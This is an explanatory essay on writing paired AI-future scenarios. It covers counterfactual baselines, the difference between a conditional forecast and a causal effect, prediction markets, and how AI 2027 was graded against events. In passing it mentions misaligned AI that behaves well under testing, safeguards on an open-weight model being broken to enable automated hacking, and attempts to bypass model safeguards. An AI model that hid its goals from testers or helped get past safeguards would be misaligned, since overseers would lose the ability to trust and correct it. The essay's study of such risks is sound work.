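# Scenario fiction and paired counterfactual worlds as a way of reasoning about AI futures

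## Scenarios, baselines and counterfactual twins

Scenario fiction describes a possible future as a dated, concrete story in which particular people, companies and governments make decisions and live with the results. A paired scenario consists of two such stories that share a starting point and, as far as the author can manage, differ only in one change and its consequences, so the author can attribute any difference in how they end to that change. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) took up the form in the 2020s, partly because the events that worry them have never happened, so there are no statistics on them. The form draws on older ideas from Cold War military planning, an oil company's strategy department and historians' arguments about what might have been.

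A pair set in the past is easier to follow than one set in the future. In reality, Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered the fission of uranium in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, after Germany had surrendered. In the altered history, the physics is discovered about a decade earlier, and any country with enough money can build the bomb in the early 1930s. Germany is rearming under Hitler, Japan has ambitions in China, the League of Nations can restrain neither, and the Depression has put millions out of work. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) sets out this pair and leaves open how the altered 1930s end. Fear of the bombs might have kept governments at peace, or a desperate government might have used them early. The paper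 concludes that a technology's effects depend heavily on when it arrives and on the society that receives it. It would be hard to conclude this from the real history alone, because there the bomb arrives only in the circumstances of 1945.

### The vocabulary

A *scenario* describes one possible future and the steps that lead to it, with or without a probability attached. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, a review of 59 papers, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) add that a scenario should trace back to current events, trends and policies. *Scenario fiction* tells a scenario as a story, with dates, actors and events, and often with invented characters or companies.

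A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, or how likely something is, and later events can count for or against it. People often read scenarios as forecasts, but a scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If a story has twenty steps, and each has a 90 percent chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent. An author can therefore consider a scenario the best single guess available and still expect it not to happen. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues added a note on this point to their scenario *AI 2027* (2025) seven months after publication. When they wrote the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across the board), but their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, were somewhat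 later.

The remaining terms describe the parts of a pair.

| Term | Meaning | In the atomic-bomb pair |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The world that serves as the reference for comparison, usually the one without the change under study | History as it happened |
| Counterfactual twin, or twin | The other world, which should match the baseline except for one change and what follows from it | The 1930s with atomic bombs |
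| Changed variable | The one thing the author deliberately sets differently | The date at which physicists learn how to make a bomb |
| Point of divergence | The date and event at which the two worlds part | An early discovery in nuclear physics |
| Background conditions | Everything the author intends to keep the same in both worlds | The Depression, German and Japanese ambitions, a weak League of Nations |

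Let *Y(x, b)* be the outcome in a world where the changed variable has the value *x* and the background conditions are *b*. The baseline is *Y(x₀, b)* and its twin is *Y(x₁, b)*. A difference between them can be attributed to the change in *x* only if *b* is the same in both.

Keeping the rest of the world the same is harder than the notation makes it look. A chain reaction runs on neutrons, which James Chadwick discovered only in 1932, so a bomb in the early 1930s requires somebody to have found them in the 1920s. The two worlds then differ years before anyone builds a weapon, and the author has to decide whether the earlier discovery would have changed the Depression or Hitler's rise. Virmajoki and Laakkonen acknowledge the common objection to counterfactual history that nobody can have direct evidence of events that did not occur. They answer that careful authors can keep such thought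 experiments under control. In a pair about the future, the objection applies to both worlds. Historians have documented the baseline of the atomic-bomb pair, but somebody writing in 2026 about two versions of 2028 has to make up both.

A pair also has a narrower use than the sets of scenarios planners usually write. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five in *The future of AI*, ranging from a new "AI winter" (a collapse in progress and investment) to an intelligence explosion. It chose diverse scenarios so that officials can test whether a policy would work in each. Working out how much difference one decision makes requires two worlds that are nearly alike.

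### From Herman Kahn to *AI 2027*

Barnett and colleagues date the use of narrative scenarios in research to the 1950s, when military planning was one of the main applications. The central figure was Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force. Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the track record of long-range forecasting, notes that people sometimes cite Kahn as a "father of scenario analysis". Kahn studied war between nuclear powers, which had never happened. According to Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) aimed to build on existing agreement about what to avoid, and to buy time.

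Kahn and Anthony Wiener combined a reference world with departures from it in *The Year 2000* (1967). They started from thirteen long-running tendencies, including population growth, urbanization, rising literacy, a growing capability for mass destruction and an increasing tempo of change. They projected these forward to get a "surprise-free" future, which they called the standard world. They then described "canonical variations" on it, in which the world became more integrated, for example, or more inward-looking, or fell into greater disarray. "Surprise-free" did not mean probable, since thirty-three years without a surprise would have been very unusual. The standard world gave the variations a common point of comparison, as baselines still do. The variations were not twins in the sense of the table above, because each changed many aspects of world politics at once. A reader could see that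 the worlds differed but could not tell which change was responsible.

The idea also appeared in *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The issue included an essay by Kahn and Wiener and material from a commission on the same subject. The commission's working session discussed "Baselines for the Future" and then "Alternative Futures".

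Pierre Wack, head of planning at Shell's French subsidiary, brought scenarios into business at the oil company. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), he focused on telling plausible stories about how the world around the company might develop, and he and his colleague Ted Newland came to define the practice there. Wack abandoned ordinary forecasts because, as he explained in *Scenarios* (1985), they had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but from the early 1970s their errors became more frequent and were sometimes enormous. He wanted executives to give up assumptions they did not know they held, above all the belief that the supply of oil had no limit.

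The oil crisis of 1973 made the scenario method famous, but accounts vary in how strongly they credit it with preparing Shell. In its own anniversary history, Shell (2013) says its decision makers were mentally ready for the worst because they had already imagined it. Harvard Business Review is more cautious, saying that the planners had "to some extent" envisioned the turmoil. Neither account can settle how much the scenarios helped, because that would require comparing Shell with an otherwise identical company that went into 1973 without them. Shell also used its scenarios outside the boardroom. While OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, and the Club of Rome, a group that warned of limits to growth, were arguing that oil was a finite resource, Shell used its scenarios to picture a future market full of innovation. The case fits a judgment from the foresight literature, quoted by Barnett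 and colleagues, that scenarios are "always selective and political".

Historians and political scientists arrived at the same method by asking what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. In a 1996 volume on how to do this rigorously, edited by Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, Steven Weber proposed using the technique to write counterfactual histories of the future. Johnson builds on Weber to write three scenarios of how new technology might turn a crisis between nuclear powers into nuclear war. One starts with an AI-enhanced cyber-attack on command networks, another with a third party's false-flag attack, and the last with disinformation that undermines confidence in a state's nuclear forces.

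Johnson's argument for the exercise rests on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been likely all along. People asked in 1913 how easily Europe could avoid a general war would have given very different answers from people asked in 2022. Planners who see the past as settled in this way also tend to expect a future much like the present. Johnson calls their shared assumptions the "official future", and blames it for the general failure to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union despite visible declines in productivity and birth rates. The official future is in effect an unwritten baseline. Paired scenarios require writing it down, which may be worth doing even if the twin turns out to be weak, because people can then challenge it.

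Writers on AI added a stricter rule for getting from one date to the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) in August 2021 for a workshop on short fictional sketches of the future. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and continued this way to 2026. He complained that most talk about AI's future was too abstract, and that most stories are written backwards, with events arranged to reach a chosen ending. This matters for paired scenarios because an author who wants the changed variable to be important will be tempted to write the twin backwards.

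Kokotajlo meant to continue the story until it reached the singularity, extinction or utopia, but the post stopped at 2026. *AI 2027*, which he published with four co-authors in April 2025, went further and prompted most of the paired scenarios that followed. Academic computing researchers were also using scenarios more often, though their work drew less attention. Barnett and colleagues found about two papers a year from 2015 to 2020 that used scenarios for emerging technologies, and fifteen in 2024. Of the 21 papers in their review that were mainly about AI, 20 date from 2022 or later.

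### The four forms in writing about AI

Four technical terms recur in these scenarios:

- *Compute* is the computing power, in practice mostly specialized chips, that developers use to train and run AI models.
- *Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to have the goals and follow the rules that its developers intend. A system is *misaligned* if training has left it with different ones, even if it behaves well when people test it.
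- *Automated AI research* means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress may speed itself up.
- *Superintelligence* is AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

Authors have presented paired scenarios in four ways, one of which is a single story with two endings. *AI 2027* has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, which diverge over whether to keep using a possibly misaligned AI. Background conditions are the same up to that decision because both endings share the text before it.

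Other scenarios compare two end states. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one world in which American AI is one to two years ahead of China's and another in which the two are nearly level. It describes the route to each world in far less detail than a month-by-month story would, so readers have fewer steps to check.

A third form is a variation on a published scenario. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the world of *AI 2027* but gives the leading American company two close rivals. The original serves as a baseline that readers may already have criticized. Anyone can write such a variation, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors invited people to do so, offering prize money for the best alternatives.

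The fourth is a single story with an epilogue on what could have been done. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) follows two fictional characters through Europe's decline until March 2031, then looks back from 2034 at the choices that led there. The baseline takes up a novella and the twin only the epilogue. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* reverses these proportions. It describes at length how the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, but for the world without that action the announcement gives little more than a date, 2030. In both cases readers can examine one world closely but have to take much of the other on trust.

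Scenarios that share a form can serve different purposes. Barnett and colleagues relay a common division of scenarios by the question they answer: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target. *AI 2027* belongs mainly with the first question, since it names predictive accuracy as its goal, although its slowdown ending was written partly to show a more hopeful outcome. *Europe 2031* says that it is not a prediction and asks readers only to find it plausible. *AI 2040* describes itself as a recommendation. If 2030 passes without an agreement between Washington and Beijing, that will count against the plan's feasibility, but it will not be a forecasting error.

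## Choosing the question the pair will answer

People use stories about the future to explore several questions, and a pair of stories answers only one of them well. Suppose a ministry is considering an international treaty to limit the training of very powerful AI systems. Its officials might want to know which futures to prepare for, how likely a catastrophe is, how much the treaty would change that likelihood, or whether the treaty's provisions would still work once companies and rival governments responded to them.

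| Question | The ministry's version | Form that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| What might happen? | What should we be ready for? | Several contrasting scenarios |
| How likely is it? | What is the chance of a catastrophe by 2050? | A forecast with a number |
| What difference would a choice make? | How far would signing the treaty lower that chance? | A pair, or a 2×2 grid if the answer may depend on a second factor |
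| Does the plan hang together? | Could inspectors, companies and rivals all do what the treaty assumes? | One detailed scenario in which people carry out the plan |

A question about how likely an event is needs a number for an answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave 70 percent. The ministry can't decide what to do from these numbers alone, but scenarios can help it decide which probabilities are worth estimating. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, points out that a strategy will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, so the planner needs to know which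 scenarios are more likely.

Checking a plan requires only one world. If the treaty needs inspectors in its first year but training them takes three years, writing a careful story about the treaty will expose the problem without a second world for comparison. The AI Futures Project's "scenario scrutiny" is this kind of check. It tests a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which the policy helps.

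Before starting on a pair, the author should be able to write its question in one sentence that names who makes the choice, what they choose, when, and which outcome the author will compare. "What would a treaty mean for AI?" is too vague. The author could instead ask, "How much would the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 fall if the American and Chinese governments signed this treaty in 2028?"

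### Learning of a treaty and making a treaty

Even a well-phrased question can be misread, because "the world with a treaty" has two meanings. A medical example shows the difference. People with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight explains in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and that randomized trials suggest taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only slightly, if at all. Learning that somebody has high vitamin D is therefore a good sign about their health, but giving them vitamin D would probably do little to improve it.

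Statisticians write the first kind of probability, a *conditional forecast*, as P(Y | X), the chance of Y given that we learn X has happened. They write the second as P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y if somebody brings X about, regardless of what would otherwise have determined whether X happens. The *effect of an intervention* is the difference between P(Y | do(X)) and P(Y | do(not X)).

Suppose widespread public worry about AI (W) has a probability of 0.5. Worried voters press governments to sign the treaty, so the probability of a treaty is 0.8 with worry and 0.2 without it. They also press for other precautions, such as tougher national laws, so worry lowers the risk of catastrophe even without a treaty. If the public is worried, the risk is 0.10 with a treaty and 0.20 without one; if not, the figures are 0.30 and 0.40. In both cases, the treaty lowers the risk by 10 percentage points.

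Among 1,000 possible worlds that follow these numbers, the catastrophes fall like this:

| Public mood | Treaty? | Worlds | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | Yes | 400 | 40 |
| Worried | No | 100 | 20 |
| Not worried | Yes | 100 | 30 |
| Not worried | No | 400 | 160 |

Someone who learns that governments have signed a treaty, and knows nothing else, should look only at the 500 worlds that have one. They contain 70 catastrophes, so P(Y | treaty) is 0.14. The 500 worlds without a treaty contain 180, so P(Y | no treaty) is 0.36. The conditional forecasts differ by 22 percentage points.

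Someone who can bring the treaty about has to consider all 1,000 worlds, because the public's mood is already set before the signing. If every world gets a treaty, there are 500 × 0.10 + 500 × 0.30 = 200 catastrophes, a risk of 0.20. If none does, there are 500 × 0.20 + 500 × 0.40 = 300, a risk of 0.30, so the treaty lowers the risk by 10 percentage points.

The other 12 points come from worry. Of the worlds with a treaty, 80 percent have a worried public, against 20 percent of those without one. Worry lowers the risk by 20 points whatever happens to the treaty, and 0.6 × 20 is 12. In symbols, with *w* standing for the public mood, the two calculations differ only in their weights:

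- P(Y | treaty) = Σ P(Y | treaty, *w*) × P(*w* | treaty)
- P(Y | do(treaty)) = Σ P(Y | treaty, *w*) × P(*w*)

A writer asked to picture "the world with a treaty" will almost always picture the conditional one, adding the marches, frightened senators and newspaper campaigns that would make a treaty believable. Asked for the world without a treaty, the same writer describes a public that is thinking about something else. Because a story follows one world, while a probability averages over many, the contrast comes out larger than 22 points. The typical treaty world is worried, with a risk of 0.10, and the typical world without a treaty is unworried, with a risk of 0.40. Two believable stories would then suggest a gap of 30 points, three times the treaty's effect, because the writer has changed the public's level of worry along with the treaty. Keeping the public equally worried in both stories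 brings the gap back to 10 points, but the writer then has to explain why a worried country failed to sign, or why an unworried one did.

The mistake can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose people worry because AI really is more dangerous in their world, so the risk when people are worried is 0.30 with a treaty and 0.40 without one, and the risk when they aren't is 0.10 with a treaty and 0.20 without. The treaty still lowers the risk by 10 percentage points in both cases. But the conditional forecasts are now 0.26 with a treaty and 0.24 without, so a reader comparing them would conclude that the treaty does slight harm.

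The right number depends on who is asking. An insurer setting a price after reading that governments have signed wants the conditional forecast, while a minister deciding whether to sign wants the effect of signing. Most paired scenarios about AI aim to influence a decision, so their writers usually want the effect too.

### Conditional forecasts and betting markets

Writers looking for numbers to support a pair will often find conditional forecasts, which are easy to misread as estimates of causal effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters on the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if large language models matched a top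 team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Part of this rise is surely an effect of that skill, which could help an attacker. But passing the test would also be a sign that models had become capable in general, sooner than most of the experts expected, so removing the one skill might not bring the risk back to 0.3 percent.

The survey also shows why conditional forecasts are useful. Most participants expected that AI would not match the virologists on the test until after 2030, but the Institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Anyone who trusted the conditional forecast then had a reason to move toward the higher estimate.

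The same experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also defended their models against attempts to bypass their safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The difference comes closer to the effect of a policy, because the respondents held the dangerous capability fixed. But a world whose governments have passed such a law probably takes biosecurity seriously in other ways, so we can't tell from the medians how much of the drop comes from these measures alone.

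One remedy is to ask forecasters to estimate AI's effect separately. Experts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* forecast that, under rapid AI progress, labour force participation (the share of adults who work or are looking for work) would fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. A scenario writer who compared today with the rapid-progress 2050 and attributed the whole fall to AI would overstate its effect by about a factor of two.

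Conditional prediction markets raise the same difficulty. Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and other people read the price as a probability, but the organizers refund all bets unless some other event happens first. The blog post *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* (philh 2024) gives an invented example in which a craze for Crocs shoes might have a 10 percent chance in worlds where the president passes a certain act of Congress and a 5 percent chance in worlds where he does not. This doesn't show that passing the act makes the craze more likely, because he might pass it only after early sales looked strong.

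*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) works through a more serious case from a play-money market. In 2022 its traders gave a 6 percent chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year, a 5 percent chance that NATO would declare a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and an 18 percent chance of a launch if it did. The chance of both events was therefore 0.05 × 0.18, or 0.9 percent. That leaves 5.1 of the 6 percentage points for worlds without a no-fly zone, and dividing by 0.95 gives a launch risk of about 5.4 percent in those worlds. On these prices a launch was 3.3 times as likely with a no-fly zone. Dynomight thinks escalation is probably the right explanation. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to send tanks as well, and a novelist writing the no-fly-zone world would invent leaders like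 these.

Letting the market make the decision does not automatically solve the problem. The economist Robin Hanson proposed *futarchy*, government guided by conditional markets, and Dynomight's objection to it uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59 percent chance that it is always heads. When the market closes, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price, pays a dollar for heads and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin. Coin A is the better flip, yet traders should pay more for B, because they will collect if it always lands heads, and if word gets out that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. A user of the betting site Manifold ran the experiment, and traders bid B far above A, as *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts.

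In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the result but disputes its importance. He argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then comes out, and somebody decides after that. His remedies are to let people with inside information trade, and to announce a decision just before making it, so that traders need not fear later news. In the Manifold experiment, the organizer revealed coin B's nature a day before the close, and by the end the prices matched the coins' real chances. The two writers agree about the mechanism but differ over how often a real government could avoid having news arrive between the pricing and the decision.

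Deciding at random works more reliably, though nobody will use it for a decision like a nuclear treaty. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes rules that give every option some chance of selection and adjust payoffs to reward honest forecasts. Dynomight suggests rolling a twenty-sided die. If it shows 20, a coin flip makes the decision. On any other number, the traders get refunds and the decision-maker chooses freely.

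Scenario writers do not face this constraint, since they can impose a treaty on their fictional world and leave the public's mood unchanged, but they cannot check the result. Both are possible only in an artificial world. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which several civilizations compete. They copy a saved game at turn 60, change one thing (for example, a civilization becomes a republic or receives 500 gold) and let the game run on. Each branch then has a real outcome against which they can score a forecast of P(Y | do(X)). Benchmarks that use real events cannot ordinarily do this, because only one history happens. Lee and colleagues call these interventions demonstrations. The results may not carry over to human opponents, because the rival civilizations follow fixed rules.

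Scenario writers who ask a forecasting program for the effect of a choice may get an association instead. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested programs trained on many past series of measurements to predict new ones. On two physical systems whose controls experimenters had set at random, the programs' predicted responses to an intervention were two to five times too small. These programs are not chatbots, but the results show that a good record at prediction does not guarantee a good answer about the effect of a choice.

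### Two worlds, four or ten

A treaty might be worth much more in some circumstances than in others, and one pair cannot show this. In the worked example it was worth 10 points in either mood, so a single pair would do. If it were worth 15 points with a worried public, which would hold governments to their promises, and only 2 points without, a pair set in a worried country would overstate its value elsewhere. The author would need a 2×2 grid, with the treaty along one side and the public mood along the other. The grid contains two pairs, one for each mood, and the fair comparisons change only the treaty. The 30-point error above came from comparing opposite corners, where both the treaty and the mood differ.

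A planner's preference about one factor may reverse when another factor changes. In an example from Convergence Analysis, a planner who considers timing and alignment separately might prefer human-level AI in twenty years to human-level AI in five, and easy alignment to hard alignment. But if alignment is easy, the earlier date might be better because the benefits would arrive sooner. Adding more factors quickly makes a full comparison impossible. Convergence Analysis counts 486 combinations in one study with five groups of factors and 15,116,544 in another with fourteen.

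People who write a wide set of scenarios spend much of their effort discarding combinations of factors, and their reasons for discarding them affect what the set can show. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote five scenarios with two endings each. It began with 25 factors, cut them to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. It then removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about ten types. It dropped worlds with powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and no large-scale misuse, and says it did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such worlds are unlikely. CFG attached no likelihoods to its scenarios, so the share of the ten endings that go badly does not indicate the chance of a bad one.

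CFG's endings include something like pairs. The two endings of its Plateau scenario are identical until a company called FrontierAI starts a last great training run in 2027, with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending the run disappoints, investors flee, and by 2029 people have cheap, modest and useful AI. In the other it succeeds, a rival releases an open-weight model of similar power four months later, and by December researchers have broken its safeguards, which sets off a wave of automated hacking. The endings differ on whether more compute still produces better AI, which no government can decide. Success also leads to disaster only because the rival releases its model, and Plateau has no ending in which the run succeeds and the rival holds back. That ending would interest a ministry most, since a law could bring it about.

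The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) made a set of five AI scenarios in 2023. It took two extremes on each of five uncertainties, cut the 32 combinations to 13 by checking which outcomes could coexist, and had experts vote for the final five. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set with six uncertainties and again describes five worlds without saying how likely each is. Officials cannot work out a policy's effect by comparing these worlds, because the worlds differ in several ways at once. Even Slow Burn and Open Frontier, which have equally slow AI progress, differ in how widely people use AI, in how many companies and countries can compete, and in security, where they score 4 and 2 out of 5. But GO-Science deliberately left UK policy out of all five, so a department can use each as a baseline and add its own policy to write the twin.

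Limiting a set to two worlds does not make it a pair in the strict sense either. Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, report an exercise by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, with 21 experts and a horizon of 2045. Four factors with two values each gave sixteen combinations, and the organizers chose two:

- a world with coordinated global governance, research led by companies, exponential progress and automation of jobs;
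- a world with fragmented governance, research led by governments, slower progress and AI that assists workers.

The worlds differ on all four factors. This would matter less if three of them followed from the fourth, and most of the experts thought the other three largely followed from who leads research. They expected company-led research to bring fast progress and automation, and government-led research to bring slower progress and support for workers, though a minority thought governments could also move fast if they pooled their resources. The pair could therefore have changed only who leads research and let the rest follow.

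The organizers deliberately gave the harsher world coordinated governance and the gentler one fragmented governance, the reverse of the obvious pairing, to avoid writing a utopia and a dystopia. When participants worked backward from 2045 to the policies Europe would need, the tension within each world brought out disagreements about redistribution and trust that a plain dystopia might have hidden. But readers can't use the two worlds to isolate the effect of government-led research, because global cooperation changes along with it. This was a reasonable trade-off for CEPS, which wanted policies suited to each future, though it would not suit an author who wants to measure the effect of one choice.

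Two worlds that differ in one respect allow a single comparison, so the author can spend the whole work showing, step by step, how that change leads to the outcome. Readers who disagree can then point to the step they reject. Five scenarios allow ten comparisons, and in the sets above nearly all of them mix several changes.

The argument against using a pair is that it leaves out the outcomes in between. A pair about whether governments sign a treaty, for example, can omit the worlds where they sign it two years late or enforce it badly. Anthropic's pair for 2028 has no world in which American AI leads China's by six months, although a reader might think that the most likely outcome. Readers also tend to see two futures as the only possible ones, particularly if one is pleasant and the other terrible, and psychologists have run experiments on how such best-case and worst-case pairs affect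 judgement. GO-Science warns that the real future will include elements from each of its scenarios. This warning matters more for a pair than for a set of five, because a reader who rejects one world has only the other left.

Authors can cover some of the cases between the two worlds with little extra work. In the treaty example, a third story in which governments sign and then cheat would show whether most of the benefit comes from the signature or from the inspections. That story would have to begin with the same public in the same mood as the other two, or the difference would again distort the comparison.

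## Writing the baseline and grading it against events

The baseline has to be written first, because the other world in the pair is compared against it. If nobody makes the change under study, later events can test only the baseline. Among AI scenarios, *AI 2027* has an unusually well documented method and record of public grading.

### Writing forward from the present

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors describe a simple procedure:

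1. They wrote the first period of the story, up to mid-2025.
2. Taking that period as given, they worked out what would happen next and wrote the following period. They repeated this until they reached an ending.
3. They scrapped the draft and did it all again.
4. Throughout, they made the story as concrete and numerical as they could, and drew on trends, war games and the comments of outside readers.

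Scrapping a finished draft can be worthwhile because a writer who works forward makes early guesses without seeing where they lead. If the companies in a story run short of electricity in its third year, the mistake may be in the first year. A second draft can fix this, though the writer knows how the first one ended and may drift back to that ending. The authors say they were not aiming at any particular ending, although they later added a more hopeful one on purpose.

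A story is easier to check against events if it gives specific numbers. Early in 2026, the story's leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, improves its algorithms 50 percent faster than it would without AI, so it makes a week and a half's worth of progress each week. By the end of 2026, OpenBrain has annualized revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. A looser claim, such as "AI is speeding up research", would have been almost impossible to score.

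AI 2027 mostly extends straight lines for compute, algorithms and test scores up to the end of 2026. The lines bend upward in 2027, when AI in the story begins to speed up AI research substantially, and AI 2027 warns that this part is much less predictable. Over that year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. The scenario says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

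Trend lines cannot show how a government will react when a rival steals its best AI model. For questions like this, *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the actors in a scenario and decide what each does next. More than 100 people also gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. It also cites Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*. In 2021 he foresaw models that reason in text before they answer, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He also expected AI propaganda to be more effective than it has been.

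### The most likely year and the median

*AI 2027* is set in the year its authors thought most likely, the *mode* of their forecast, although their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 percent in 2027, 14 percent in 2028 and 11 percent in 2029, and spreads the other 49 percent thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50 percent. This forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 74 percent chance that AGI will come later.

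Forecasts about AI often have this lopsided shape, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could take decades. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of this by June 2027, 50 percent by January 2030 and 90 percent by October 2070. That puts 40 percent of his probability in the two and a half years before his median and another 40 percent in the four decades after it.

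The mode suits a story better than the median does. A writer who set the story at the median would have to invent something that held AI back until then, such as a chip shortage, a war or a dead end in research, and any one of these may be less likely than a path with no such obstacle. Kahn and Wiener made a similar choice with their "surprise-free" world.

Many readers thought the authors expected AGI by 2027. In November 2025, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is close, treated Kokotajlo's later dates as a retreat in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Kokotajlo replied to coverage of this kind that his team's forecasts had been later than 2027 when they published the scenario and were now slightly later still, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of an article in The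 Guardian. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a clarification subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". Three months later, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) still described the scenario's speed as the authors' "expected pace", although their median forecasts had always been slower than the story.

### What detail does to a forecast and to a comparison

The twenty-step story described earlier, in which each step is 90 percent likely, has only a 12 percent chance of coming true in full. On average, just under eight steps come true before the first one fails, and the odds are slightly better than even that at least one of the first seven fails. Each added detail can only lower the probability of the whole story, even when it makes the story more believable.

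The final outcome is more likely than the story as a whole, which has a 12 percent chance, because other routes can lead to the same outcome. If half of the futures that depart from the story also end there, the outcome's probability is 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.88, or 56 percent. Marcus wrote that there was a "vastly higher probability" of the future not going as the scenario described. That is true of any detailed scenario, so we learn little from it about whether AI will automate its own research by a given year.

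The two worlds in a pair share many details. Let *d* stand for all of these shared details. The gap between the worlds is E(*d*) = Y(*x₁*, *d*) − Y(*x₀*, *d*), so anything that adds the same amount to both terms cancels out. The shared details are a problem only if the gap depends on them. Suppose the shared details in a pair of stories about an AI treaty have a 12 percent chance of coming true, and the treaty lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in the worlds where they do.

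| Worlds | Chance | Treaty's effect if the details don't matter | Treaty's effect if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared details come true | 12% | 10 points | 10 points |
| They don't | 88% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Average over all worlds | | 10 points | about 3 points |

If the details don't matter, the pair gives the right answer even though its world will probably never exist. If they do matter, the pair can still be correct about that world, but a minister who relied on its 10-point figure would overestimate the treaty's effect more than threefold.

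An author can test each shared detail by changing it and checking whether both worlds change in the same way. What a treaty does will rarely depend on the name of a company or the city where the delegations meet, but it might depend on the size of the leading company's lead or the amount of compute a government could hide from inspectors. Details that appear in only one world do not cancel out when the two are compared.

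### The grades of February and August 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a method in which forecasters write a detailed trajectory, wait, and then check whether events are roughly on track or have gone in a different direction. If events are on track, the forecasters estimate how fast events are moving compared with the story, then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

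In February 2026 the graders found progress on the measurable predictions running at about 65 percent of the story's pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The main comparisons were:

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
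| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | about October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Personal-assistant agents | On sale, but few people use them | Much the same |

The test score had started at 72 percent, so it rose by only about a fifth as much as predicted. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found similar errors in a survey of forecasts for 2025. Respondents predicted a score of 88 percent on the same test by the end of the year, but the actual figure was 81. Their forecast for the AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual total.

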